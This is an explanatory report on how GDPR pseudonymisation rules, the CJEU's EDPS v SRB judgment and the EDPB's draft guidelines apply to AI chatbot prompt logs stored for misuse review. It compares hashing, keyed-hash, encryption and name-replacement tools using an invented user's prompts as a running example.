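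Business groups were more concerned about the draft's scope. AmCham EU (2025), which represents American companies in Europe, wanted the domain to exclude unauthorised third parties and wanted companies to be able to define it with legal and contractual safeguards. It also argued that public sources should not automatically count as additional information. The draft already lets the controller choose whether to include outsiders in the domain, and public sources matter only to the extent that they are reasonably available. The EDPB does not accept contracts without enforcement, which seems right for prompts, because a reviewer's promise not to search for the bakery gives much less protection than a workstation that can't run the search.

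A larger dispute was over whose ability to identify people should count. CIPL, a data-policy think tank, asked the EDPB to take the data holder's perspective and to wait for the Court's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about pseudonymised comments that an EU body had passed to a consultancy. Others accused the EDPB of misunderstanding the Court's test of identifiability. Stalla-Bourdillon replied that the draft is compatible with the case law, though it does not discuss it. A controller can still show, by thoroughly evaluating the risk, that data is anonymous for a recipient, but until it does, everyone should treat the data as pseudonymised.

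After the Court's ruling in September 2025, the EDPB held an online meeting that December to discuss the consequences. Its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) lists 115 participants, including 61 from companies or business associations and 8 from NGOs or consumer organisations. Some argued that pseudonymised data could be anonymous for a processor that can't re-identify anyone. Others replied that a processor acts for the controller, so the controller's perspective should apply to both. In its July 2026 draft on anonymisation, the EDPB agreed with the second group, reasoning that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

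Participants also disagreed about whether a controller should have to consider hackers and how much to rely on contracts. Several wanted everyone to presume that the data is personal for a recipient unless someone has proved and documented that it is anonymous. They also raised a difficult case that applies directly to prompts. The EDPB records a concern that recipients with far more knowledge than the controller, such as cloud and AI providers, may be very good at re-identifying people.

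Google (2025) objected to the passages on users' rights. It argued that if a user supplies her pseudonym and asks for her data, making the recipient re-identify her would undermine the purpose of pseudonymising it. One of the EDPB's examples suggests a way to avoid this. A company that knows its customers only by pseudonyms lets them log in through an outside identity service, which confirms the pseudonym. The company then hands over the data without learning anyone's legal name. This answers the objection where such a login exists, but not for someone who has lost access to her account.

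The complaint about measurement has had the weakest reply so far. Privacy Laws & Business noted that the draft leaves open how an organisation should assess in practice whether its pseudonymisation is effective. At the December meeting, participants asked for clear thresholds and for guidance on managing keys, and Inside Privacy reports that an official from the Italian data protection authority invited them to send in technical examples. "Insignificant" still has no numerical threshold, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same treated prompts.

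The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) mentions reports that the member states' compromise text had dropped this proposal, but in September 2026 Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce zmiany RODO. Po pseudonimizacji nie będzie ochrony* (2026) reported that governments were still negotiating over whether the GDPR should cover pseudonymised data. Under the Commission's version, the log would still be personal data for a provider that also holds the key, because that provider can identify its users at any time.

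### What pseudonymisation earns under Articles 6(4), 25 and 32

The GDPR does not oblige controllers in general to pseudonymise, so a provider will want to know what it gets in return.

The clearest benefit is under Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data each purpose needs. A reviewer who can judge a prompt without knowing whose it is does not need the name, and the second design withholds it. The design also makes it harder for the provider to use the data for other purposes. For example, a sales team that obtained the review log could not contact the user labelled U-4471. The EDPB cautions that pseudonymisation alone will normally not be enough to satisfy Article 25, although it may make some other measures unnecessary.

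Article 6(4) applies when a controller wants to use data for a purpose other than the one it collected the data for. Unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the controller must check that the two purposes are compatible. The factors include the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards in place, and pseudonymisation can help with both. In the EDPB's example, a web shop wants to find out which products people buy together. It gives stripped purchase histories to analysts who have no other customer data, and they produce only aggregate results and erase the data afterwards. A provider could make a similar case for studying misuse trends in its review log. It would still have to consider the other factors, such as how sensitive the prompts are and what users expected when they wrote them.

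Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and names both pseudonymisation and encryption as possible measures. Here the provider has to include thieves in the pseudonymisation domain, and a thief can search online for details in the prompts with little time pressure. The EDPB states that a controller can't rely on the team being small and closed to prevent identification from indirect identifiers when the threat comes from outside. A lightly edited version of Petra's prompt might therefore count as pseudonymised for six reviewers in a locked room but contribute very little to the security Article 32 requires against theft. Encrypting the stored log does more for security. If someone steals a readable copy, they can study the text, and the provider may have to tell users about the theft even though the lookup table is safe.

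## Work out for whom the stored prompts remain personal data

A log that meets the definition in Article 4(5) is still personal data for the provider that pseudonymised it. Whether it is also personal data for someone who receives a copy depends on whether that recipient can find out who the data is about. This matters to Petra Lang because if her prompt is not personal data for a company, that company has no GDPR duties when handling it, so it needs no legal basis for reading the prompt and doesn't have to report a leak.

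The leading judgment is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2025. The case concerned investors in a failed Spanish bank, but the data closely resembled a prompt log. The investors typed free text into a form, software labelled it with random codes, and an outside firm read it without seeing the list that linked the codes to names.

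### The investors' comments and their codes

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español and arranged its sale. It later had to decide whether to compensate the bank's shareholders and creditors, so it asked the consultancy Deloitte to estimate whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. In August 2018 the SRB invited the shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision.

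They first had to register with proof of their identity and of what they had owned. Only a few SRB employees could see this registration data. Those who qualified received a personal link to a form with seven questions and limited space for answers. 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, and each comment got a random 33-digit code. The SRB employees who read the comments could not see the registration data or the key that linked codes to people.

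The SRB filtered out duplicate comments and sorted the rest by theme. In June 2019 it gave a small number of Deloitte staff access, on a secure server, to the 1,104 comments about Deloitte's valuation. Deloitte saw the codes, but only the SRB could link them to names. The SRB used the codes so that it could later prove, in court if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

Investors then sent five complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, although the law requires an institution to tell people who will receive their personal data. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. The EDPS disagreed and reprimanded the SRB in June 2020. In a revised decision that November, it kept the finding but took no corrective action because of the SRB's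 safeguards.

The SRB challenged that decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and won in April 2023. The General Court found two faults in the EDPS's reasoning. The EDPS had assumed that the comments related to their authors without examining their content, purpose or effect. It had also asked whether the SRB could identify the authors, when it should have asked whether Deloitte could.

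The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, while the European Commission sided with the SRB. At the hearing the EDPS argued that the SRB had given Deloitte everything needed to identify the authors except the table of names, and that the two were working towards the same purpose. It therefore called judging the data separately from Deloitte's position "wholly artificial". It also warned that anonymising data would become too easy if a controller only had to give the data to one organisation and the identities to another. A provider does roughly this when it sends a coded prompt log to an outside reviewer.

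### What the Court of Justice decided

In its judgment of 4 September 2025, the CJEU agreed with the EDPS that the comments related to their authors. It held that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are necessarily closely linked to that person, so the EDPS did not also need to analyse their purpose and effect. Petra's prompt is a question rather than an opinion, but it describes her circumstances and what she wants to do, so a provider would struggle to argue that it does not relate to her. It also relates to Jonas Wirth, because he is its subject.

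The CJEU rejected the EDPS's main argument on identifiability, holding that the mere existence of a key does not make pseudonymised data personal in all cases and for everyone. The data may be non-personal for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient cannot undo the protective measures while it handles the data, and if those measures actually prevent it from attributing the data to anyone by other means, such as cross-checking with other information.

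The CJEU did not need to decide whether Deloitte met those conditions, so it left the question open. It held that the duty to inform people about recipients applies when the controller collects the data, and depends on whether the controller itself can identify those people. The SRB could identify every author, so it should have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. A provider would therefore have to tell users about an outside review company even if the log would be anonymous in that company's hands.

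The CJEU set aside the General Court's ruling and sent back one remaining argument, about the SRB's right to good administration. The parties then dropped the case. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025 and that an EDPS official called the CJEU's judgment "fully valid and binding". The judgment therefore stands, but neither court has applied the two conditions to the comments, so a provider can't treat what the SRB did as an example of enough protection.

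The case interprets Regulation 2018/1725, which covers the EU's institutions, and not the GDPR. This makes no practical difference here. The CJEU described the two regulations' definitions of personal data as essentially identical and held that courts must interpret them in the same way. The wording on pseudonymisation also matches.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Both sides in *EDPS v SRB* relied on *Breyer*, the 2016 judgment that is the source of the modern test. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. A website operator couldn't name a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The CJEU held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator had legal means of getting the missing information from the internet provider, for instance through the authorities after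 a cyberattack.

So a key that someone else holds counts if the holder of the data has a realistic way to get it. *Breyer* excludes means that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation turn this into a list of objective factors: the data themselves, the setting in which people handle them, what additional information is available, how much time and money it would take to get that information, and the technology.

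- A holder that can't identify anyone itself may be able to hire someone who can, and the EDPB counts this as one of the holder's means.
- A ban in a contract does not count as a ban by law, because the parties can change it or ignore it.
- A ban by law normally counts, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it.
- "We have no reason to look" is weak evidence, because motives change and identification can happen by accident or under compulsion.
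- AI agents are likely to make identification cheaper and quicker, especially where it means gathering scattered public information.

The last point makes old assessments unreliable. In 2016 it took a person an afternoon to search for the bakery and its former employees, but software can now do the same for thousands of prompts.

The CJEU added that non-personal data can become personal when it is passed on. Suppose that a review contractor can't identify Petra but sends her prompt to a freelance translator who grew up in Lindau and knows the bakery. The prompt is then personal data for the translator, and indirectly for the contractor as well. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) points out that a recipient holding non-personal data may therefore need safeguards to show that it tried to prevent identification by others, even though data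 protection law doesn't apply to it.

### The same log in four places

The table applies the test to four holders of the log. Two holders have two rows each because the answer depends on their role or on who has the encryption key.

| Holder | Personal data for this holder? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider with the re-identification key | Yes | Settled by *EDPS v SRB* |
| Review team in the same company, without the key | Yes | Inference, but a safe one |
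| Outside contractor without the key, working on the provider's instructions | Yes | The CJEU left it open; the EDPB's draft gives this answer |
| Outside organisation without the key, using the log for its own purposes | Probably, if it gets whole prompts | The test is settled; the result is inference |
| Customer storing encrypted records, with the decryption key | Yes | Inference from the ordinary definition |
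| Customer storing encrypted records that only the provider can decrypt | Probably | Inference, mostly from the EDPB's draft |

The SRB had the information needed to attribute the comments to the people who wrote them, so the CJEU treated the comments as personal data for the SRB despite the codes. The stored prompts are likewise personal data for a provider that can look up U-4471, no matter how rarely it does so or how many approvals a lookup requires.

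**The review team.** Like a team reviewing masked prompts, the SRB's own readers could see neither names nor the key. The CJEU nevertheless considered the SRB as a whole. Nobody had argued that the readers should count separately, so this isn't strictly a ruling on the point, but the opposite result would be very strange, because the GDPR imposes its duties on controllers and a department is not a controller. If separating teams were enough to take data outside the law, any company could escape it by reorganising its staff. In-house masking is therefore a safeguard for personal data, which is also how Recital 29 treats it.

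**The outside contractor.** Most review contractors would presumably be processors, because they would apply the provider's usage rules on the provider's instructions. The CJEU never decided how to treat a processor without the key, because the EDPS didn't argue that Deloitte was a processor until the appeal. Chiara notes that on a literal reading, a processor that can't identify anyone holds no personal data, so the GDPR's rules for processors don't apply, and it might even reuse the data to train algorithms.

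Under the EDPB's draft, whether a processor's data is personal depends on the controller's perspective. In its example, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the agency must treat the extracts as personal data too. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) quotes similar advice from the British data protection authority, which applies the recipient's perspective only to organisations that are neither processors nor joint controllers. A provider should assume that its contractor's data is also judged from the provider's perspective. This is the safer assumption, because an unnecessary processing contract costs some legal fees, while a missing one would leave Petra's prompt with a company that had no duty to secure it.

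The position is different for an organisation with its own purposes, such as a university that receives the log and decides for itself how to study misuse. When the EDPB discusses a hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute, it judges from the institute's perspective whether the data are personal. The university could therefore argue that it meets the CJEU's two conditions.

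The university's argument would be weaker than Deloitte's. Deloitte received answers to seven questions about one bank, already filtered and grouped by theme. *When data relate to us*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, calls that dataset unusual for this reason. Prompts can be about anything, including other people. The SRB also gave every comment its own code, whereas U-4471 links everything Petra has typed for up to 60 days, so each further prompt gives the university more to cross-check. The university might succeed with short, heavily treated extracts that share no pseudonym, but those would be little use for studying patterns of misuse.

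Any right to ask for an identity would further weaken the university's argument. If the agreement let the university request the name behind U-4471 when it found something alarming, it would have a way to get the missing information, much like the website operator in *Breyer*. A safer agreement would let the university report the pseudonym and have the provider act without telling the university who the person was.

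Even that may not be enough, because on the EDPB's broad view of identification, an outside body whose report leads to the suspension of U-4471 has arguably identified Petra without learning her name. The CJEU did not address this situation, since Deloitte was assessing arguments about a valuation and took no decisions about the people who made them. Stalla-Bourdillon warns against a definition that plays down singling people out where it can harm them, such as by taking action against them. Her warning applies particularly to misuse review, because its purpose is to take action against individuals.

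**The customer.** A bank might run a customer-service bot on the provider's model and store the encrypted abuse-monitoring records on its own servers. If the bank has the decryption key, it can read the prompts and look up user 52 in its customer files, so the records are personal data for the bank. Encryption only protects them from people without the key.

If only the provider can decrypt the stored prompts, the bank cannot read them. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting who can read the data, but it counts decryption controlled by another party among the possible means of identifying people. When the bank is the controller and the provider its processor, the bank can normally require the provider to decrypt the records or return them, which gives it a legal way to obtain the contents. When the provider is the controller for abuse monitoring and the bank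 merely stores the records for it, the bank is a processor, and the EDPB would assess whether the data are personal from the provider's perspective. The bank therefore holds personal data in both cases, though no court has tested this reasoning. A readable timestamp next to each encrypted record would make it even harder for the bank to argue otherwise, because it could match the times against its own logs.

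### How far the EDPB's draft can be relied on

Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, describes the EDPB's draft as "recipient-specific". This is a notable change, since the EDPB had backed the EDPS in court. Under the draft, a controller should identify everyone for whom the data should be anonymous and assess the means available to each. This approach follows the legal test closely, but a controller can easily overlook something that a recipient knows.

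A controller may instead use a simplified approach, ignoring the differences between recipients and checking whether anyone could identify the people. This will sometimes treat anonymous data as personal, so it errs on the side of caution. It is also much less work for a log of whole prompts, because someone could nearly always identify the people.

Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every individual in it. If some records are still personal data and nobody handles them separately, the controller has to treat the whole set as personal data. A handful of overlooked CVs would be enough to bring a log of ten million prompts under this rule. A provider could reduce the problem by sending an outside researcher a few hundred checked records instead of the full log.

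Chatzitheodorou also points out that the draft does not yet address cases where a patient may be identifiable from a relative's genetic data that neither the hospital nor the research institute holds. Prompts raise a similar difficulty, because a friend of Jonas's who knows about the changed locks could recognise Petra through him. The draft lists friends and neighbours among those who may be able to identify someone, but it leaves the controller to judge how likely they are to see the data or help someone who has seen them.

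The EDPB accepted comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026. Until it adopts a final version, the draft (version 1.0) is the text to work from. Final guidelines wouldn't bind the courts either, but they would show how national authorities intend to enforce the law. The recipient-specific test is unlikely to disappear, because it comes from the CJEU. The treatment of processors is more likely to change, because it rests on the EDPB's reading of the purpose of the processor rules.

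### The Commission's proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, after the judgment, the Commission proposed to add the recipient's perspective to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposed text, as Chiara quotes it, information about a person would not be personal data for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person". It would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and would not become so just because a potential later recipient could identify them.

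A separate article would let the Commission specify when data resulting from pseudonymisation are no longer personal data for certain organisations.

According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the Commission argues that the new definition codifies recent case law, and business groups expect it to make anonymisation easier. One reasonable argument for the definition is that a company that can't tell who Petra is can't answer her request for a copy of her data. The CJEU has also remarked that the law cannot impose duties that require identification on an organisation with no way to identify anyone. But Article 11 of the GDPR already excuses a controller from several of those duties if it can show that it can't identify the person, without removing the rest of the law's protection.

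The claim to codify the case law is well supported for the first two parts of the definition and less so for the last. In the translator example, the CJEU's rule makes Petra's prompt personal data for the contractor indirectly, once the contractor passes it on. Under the Commission's text, the contractor could reply that what the translator might recognise does not affect whether the prompt is personal data for the contractor. The text also has no exception for processors, so a review contractor could argue that it holds no personal data at all.

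In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS urged governments to reject the change. GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* notes that they supported the wider effort to simplify the rules but objected firmly to this part. Chiara adds that civil society groups and scholars feared that a complex, context-based assessment would become a simple yes or no. That fear seems justified for prompts, because whether a reviewer can identify Petra depends on the other prompts the reviewer has seen and on who else sees the text. The organisation answering the question would also benefit from a "no".

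National governments sided with the critics. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported on a leaked compromise text of 20 February 2026 that dropped the new definition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and the removal of the Commission's proposed powers over pseudonymisation. In comments published in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France approved of keeping the current definition as the CJEU interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to addressing the issue another way.

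*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that the governments were leaving interpretation to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The complaint has some basis, because the EDPB argued in court for a broader reading than the CJEU accepted. But its draft of July 2026 follows the judgment on recipients, so there is less reason to change the definition to correct the EDPB's reading.

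The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards. The definition could still change, because the Council must negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission in trilogue, and Parliament's members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by the count of the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

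The existing definition is still the law in December 2026. A provider designing a log now should treat the log as personal data in all four places and not rely on a review contract that works only if the Commission's proposed definition passes.

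## Replace identities in accounts and in prompt text

In Petra Lang's log entry, the provider has to replace her email address with U-4471 and also find and replace Jonas Wirth's name in the sentence she typed.

### Four ways to make an account pseudonym

The simplest method is a lookup table. *On overview of existing pseudonymisation techniques* (Drogkaris, 2021) gives an invented example in which Mary Adams becomes 1, John Brown becomes 2, and the organisation keeps the list of pairs as its "pseudonymisation secret". Consecutive numbers would reveal the order in which people signed up, so a provider would draw random numbers and check that no two accounts share one. The provider can use the table to find the pseudonym for a person or the person behind a pseudonym. The drawback, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, is that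 the provider has to store a potentially large set of personal data securely.

A plain hash needs no table. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, always gives the same output for the same input, and cannot practically be reversed. Notes from a workshop of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describe hashing as a one-way mapping from patient to pseudonym. But hashing gives little protection when there are few possible inputs, because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results with the pseudonym.

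Suppose a provider identifies accounts by ten-digit phone numbers and replaces each number with its hash. There are at most ten billion possible numbers, so a computer that hashes a million a second can hash them all in less than three hours and match every pseudonym in the log to its phone number. ENISA's *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019) covers this brute-force attack along with dictionary search, which tries only likely inputs. Dictionary search is the bigger danger for email addresses, since attackers can start from lists of addresses leaked by other companies.

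A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so the pseudonym is HMAC(key, account identifier). HMAC is the most common message authentication code. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* describes these codes as similar to hash functions but stronger because of the key. Someone who knows Petra's phone number but not the key can no longer compute her pseudonym. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^77, and trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 4 × 10^63 years.

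This protection requires a random key, because an attacker can guess a password that someone chose. Nobody in the pseudonymisation domain should be able to run the function either, even if they can't see the key. If the reviewers' software had a search box that converted phone numbers into pseudonyms, a reviewer could type in a neighbour's number and read the neighbour's prompts.

The key's holder can reverse a keyed hash by the same kind of enumeration, as in the earlier attack log example. At a million hashes a second, ten million accounts take ten seconds, so it is misleading to call an HMAC pseudonym "one-way". Because reversal relies on enumeration, it needs both the key and a list of accounts, and different people can hold them.

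The last method is to encrypt the account identifier. The holder can decrypt it directly and, according to the ENISA notes, has to store only the key. The encryption must always give the same output for the same account. Most encryption software is designed to vary its output, which would give Petra a new pseudonym in every record.

| Method | What has to stay secret | How the holder gets back to the account | What someone with only the log can do |
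|---|---|---|---|
| Random lookup table | The table | Finds the row | Nothing with the code itself |
| Plain hash | There is no secret | Hashes every account and compares | Hashes guesses and compares |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | The key | Hashes every account with the key and compares | Nothing with the code itself |
| Encryption with a fixed output | The key | Decrypts | Nothing with the code itself |

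The three usable methods differ in how they handle theft and deletion. A thief with the log and the encryption key can read every address at once, while a thief with the log and the HMAC key still has to guess addresses. The lookup table makes it easiest to remove the link between one person and their pseudonym. If Petra closes her account, the provider can delete her row without affecting anyone else. A keyed hash of a random internal account number works almost as well, because once the provider has deleted Petra from its account database, the holder can match U-4471 to a number but not to a person.

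Short codes like U-4471 are easy to read, but two accounts can receive the same one. If a provider with ten million accounts cuts each keyed hash to 32 bits, it should expect about 11,600 pairs of accounts to share a pseudonym. A reviewer who suspends one account in such a pair might also suspend an unrelated user's account. At 64 bits, the expected number of shared pairs falls to about 0.000003.

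### Four requests under two key lifetimes

How long a key stays in use determines which of Petra's records a reviewer can connect. Suppose she sends four requests in June, each in a new session. The table compares a keyed hash that uses a new key for every session with one that uses the same key for 30 days from 1 June.

| Date | What Petra asks | Pseudonym with session keys | Pseudonym with a 30-day account key |
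|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | How small tracking devices work | S-81F2 | U-4471 |
| 10 June | How to read her former husband's messages unnoticed | S-07C9 | U-4471 |
| 14 June | How to save threatening messages so that nobody can dispute them | S-E3A4 | U-4471 |
| 19 June | What evidence a court needs for a protection order | S-5B60 | U-4471 |

With session keys, these four records are unconnected. The second looks like the start of a stalking case, and its reviewer has no indication that the others exist. With the account key, the records form a sequence, and the last two requests make it more likely that Petra is frightened and collecting evidence in a way that may be illegal. Linkage would help to clear her here, although people discussing misuse usually present it as a way to catch someone.

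The 30-day key has the boundary problem described earlier, because Petra's pseudonym changes on 1 July. The overlapping 60-day pseudonyms solve this by keeping two keys in use at a time. Once the last record made with a key has expired, the provider can delete that key, but it must first save the links for any accounts still under investigation or appeal. After the deletion, nobody can resolve the other pseudonyms made with that key.

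### Replacing names inside the prompt

In prompt text, software has to detect each name, choose a substitute, use the same substitute every time the name recurs, and store the pair so that someone can restore the original. *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (Hou, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to detection, generation of substitutes, and replacement. The framework restores the original text by running the replacement in reverse.

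The goal was to let users hide names from a cloud model and still get good answers. A model with 14 billion parameters stood in for the cloud service, and one with 1.5 billion ran on the user's side. On a question-answering test, the larger model scored 79.1 with the original text and 76.6 with the best replacement method, while the small model alone scored 58.6. Translation quality fell proportionally more, from 12.2 to 10.5 on a standard score.

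But their best detector found only 65.7% of the names of people, places and organisations. The other third stayed in the text, which probably made the scores higher than they would have been if every name had been replaced. That would be far too many names to leave in a review log, and much more work has gone into detection in more recent systems.

### Veil-Then-Reveal, step by step

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that runs on the user's device and treats the provider as untrusted.

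1. Detection software marks each personal item in the prompt with its position and type. There are eight types: US social security numbers, phone numbers, card numbers, dates, people, places, organisations and email addresses.
2. The device creates a random 256-bit master key and derives the others from it with HKDF, a standard function for making new keys from an existing one. The session key is HKDF(master key, session identifier). From the session key it derives one key for numbers and dates, HKDF(session key, "syntactic"), and one for names, HKDF(session key, "semantic"). A new session identifier therefore changes everything below it.
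3. It encrypts numbers with format-preserving encryption, which turns digits into the same number of other digits. For 479-13-8850, the software sets the hyphens aside, encrypts 479138850 as 790880367 and puts the hyphens back, giving 790-88-0367.
4. Dates need an extra step, because most eight-digit strings are not dates. The software numbers the 73,049 days from 1900 to 2099, encrypts the day's number and converts the result back into a date. In one example, 24 July 1985 becomes 1 October 1946.
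5. It replaces names from a prepared list of the same type. The position in the list is HMAC(names key, type, attempt number, name) modulo the length of the list. Marie Curie becomes Ágnes Orosz every time she appears in the session. If another name already has that substitute, the software raises the attempt number by one and tries again.
6. Nobody can work back from Ágnes Orosz using the key alone, so the software saves the pair in a table on the device, which the paper calls a vault.
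7. When the model's answer arrives, the software decrypts the numbers, looks up the names and shows the user the restored text. It discards the keys and the vault when the session ends.

The detector found 97.9% of 11,322 annotated items in 10,000 synthetic documents. In a sample of 1,000 of these documents, 2.9% of the personal values still reached the model word for word. In 664 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, 27.0% did, compared with 95.1% without protection. The 27.0% figure is the better guide to a prompt log, and it suggests that synthetic tests considerably understate the problem. In their answers, three models repeated between 42% and 80% of the substitutes, and the software restored all of these exactly.

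Veil-Then-Reveal has almost the opposite aim from misuse review. Elmahallawy and colleagues prove that, if the cryptography is sound, a provider has almost no better than even odds of telling whether two sessions mention the same person. This requires a new key for each session, because under one long-lived key a name would always get the same substitute. With a second session key, Marie Curie becomes Lucie Musil. If Petra used the system while logged in, her four requests would still carry U-4471, but Jonas would have a different name in each, and she would appear to be pursuing several men.

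The provider could not unmask anyone in the text either, because the vault never leaves her device and disappears when the session ends. A real stalker could also use the same software to hide the victim's name. The threat model assumes an honest user and a curious provider, but misuse review has to allow for dishonest users.

A provider can still use the method if it runs the replacement on its own servers after its classifiers have processed the original prompt, and keeps the vault for as long as it keeps the record. It also has to choose how widely each substitute applies.

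- With a key for each session, a reviewer can follow Jonas through one conversation.
- With a key for each account, the reviewer can see that all of Petra's requests concern the same man.
- With one key for the whole log, the reviewer can also see that five accounts are harassing him, but anyone with access to the log can collect everything that any user has written about him.

The account key seems the best default. Software could still compare the original names across accounts and alert a reviewer to a coordinated campaign without giving Jonas the same substitute everywhere.

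If the provider derives all its account keys from one master key, anyone with the master key can recompute June's keys after the provider deletes them. Keys that are meant to expire therefore have to be random and independent of each other.

### How often the tools miss something

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, October 2026) compared five open tools on Russian and UK English documents, along with pii-roundtrip, an engine Beskorovainyi built on the two strongest of them. The final test used 1,000 synthetic documents in each language, including contracts, business letters and hospital discharge summaries. Beskorovainyi published the test files, the decision rules and the run plan before running any tool on the files. About 40% of the documents contained deliberate noise such as typos, and most of those also had numbers in awkward formats, for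 example written out in words.

A document counted as leaking if even one complete personal value stayed visible.

| Tool | Language | Documents with a leak | Identity, bank and card numbers found | Names, addresses and organisations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pii-roundtrip | UK English | 0.2% | 100% | 99.98% |
| GLiNER Guard | UK English | 58.3% | 95.4% | 88.9% |
| Presidio | UK English | 61.1% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
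| OpenAI privacy-filter | UK English | 81.1% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | UK English | 100% | 68.1% | 51.5% |
| pii-roundtrip | Russian | 0.3% | 100% | 99.93% |
| pii-guard | Russian | 60.8% | 92.4% | 73.4% |
| Presidio | Russian | 87.1% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | Russian | 97.0% | 95.8% | 74.2% |
| GLiNER Guard | Russian | 99.6% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

(Presidio leaks in fewer UK documents than OpenAI's filter despite finding fewer names and addresses. The leak count ignores an address that a tool has only half hidden, whereas the last column treats it as a miss.)

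GLiNER Guard, the best of the existing tools in English, missed names most often. It left a name visible in 328 documents, a National Health Service number in 142, a National Insurance number in 123, an international bank account number in 123 and a card number in 109. Typically it replaced someone's full name in the body of a letter but missed the signature. Some failures come from a tool's scope. The Russian tool pii-guard has no category for organisations, and its leak rate falls from 60.8% to 31.5% when they are excluded. GLiNER Guard leaked in 38.3% of the clean UK documents and 86.0% of the noisy ones, which is a concern for prompts that people type in a hurry.

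Part of the problem is that small miss rates add up. A UK document in this test held about 26 values. If a tool found 98% of values and its misses were independent, it would leak at least one value in about 41% of documents (1 − 0.98^26). A single prompt containing one name would leak 2% of the time, but if forty prompts from U-4471 each contained one name, the chance of at least one leak would be about 55%. Because a stable pseudonym links those prompts, a leak of Petra's own name would identify the whole sequence as hers.

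A provider shouldn't expect the engine's impressive 0.2% on real prompts, because Beskorovainyi developed the engine over six earlier rounds on documents from the same generator. The engine and the generator also share the code that checks whether identity numbers are valid, and Beskorovainyi calls the results for those numbers "close to circular". The engine's most useful idea is easy to copy. Once it finds a name anywhere in a document, it replaces every other mention, including the one in the signature.

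Beskorovainyi also tested restoring the names. Two local models wrote a summary and a reply for each of 190 documents per language, with placeholders such as [PERSON_1] instead of names. In English, one placeholder failed across 760 answers. In Russian, with the worse model, the engine restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Most of the errors were surnames with the wrong grammatical ending. The models also invented placeholders that didn't correspond to anyone.

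Grammar matters less for a review log, because the provider can restore the original prompt and doesn't have to fit names into a new answer. However, the engine had also stored 30 of 1,027 Russian names wrongly, for example "Timofya" instead of "Timofey". In abuse monitoring, such a mistake could send the police to the wrong person. The vault should keep the exact characters the user typed, and the software should check that it can rebuild the original prompt before anyone relies on it.

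### Testing the text before a reviewer sees it

*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) adds a test between replacing identities and releasing the text. Its system, DR-SL, is meant for people who send text to a cloud model, but the same test could be used to check a record before a reviewer opens it.

DR-SL first lists the sensitive values in the text, using fixed patterns and a local language model, and removes or generalises them. The local model then acts as an attacker, answering at least 75 questions about the hidden values from the treated text alone. The text passes if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is no higher than 5%. The test uses this many questions because the interval is too wide with only a few. With no correct answers, the upper end is 4.9% for 75 questions but 39% for six.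 A second set of questions checks whether the text still contains what the task needs. If the text fails the first test, the software strengthens the treatment of one value at a time without letting usefulness fall below a minimum. If the text still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the software sends it to a person.

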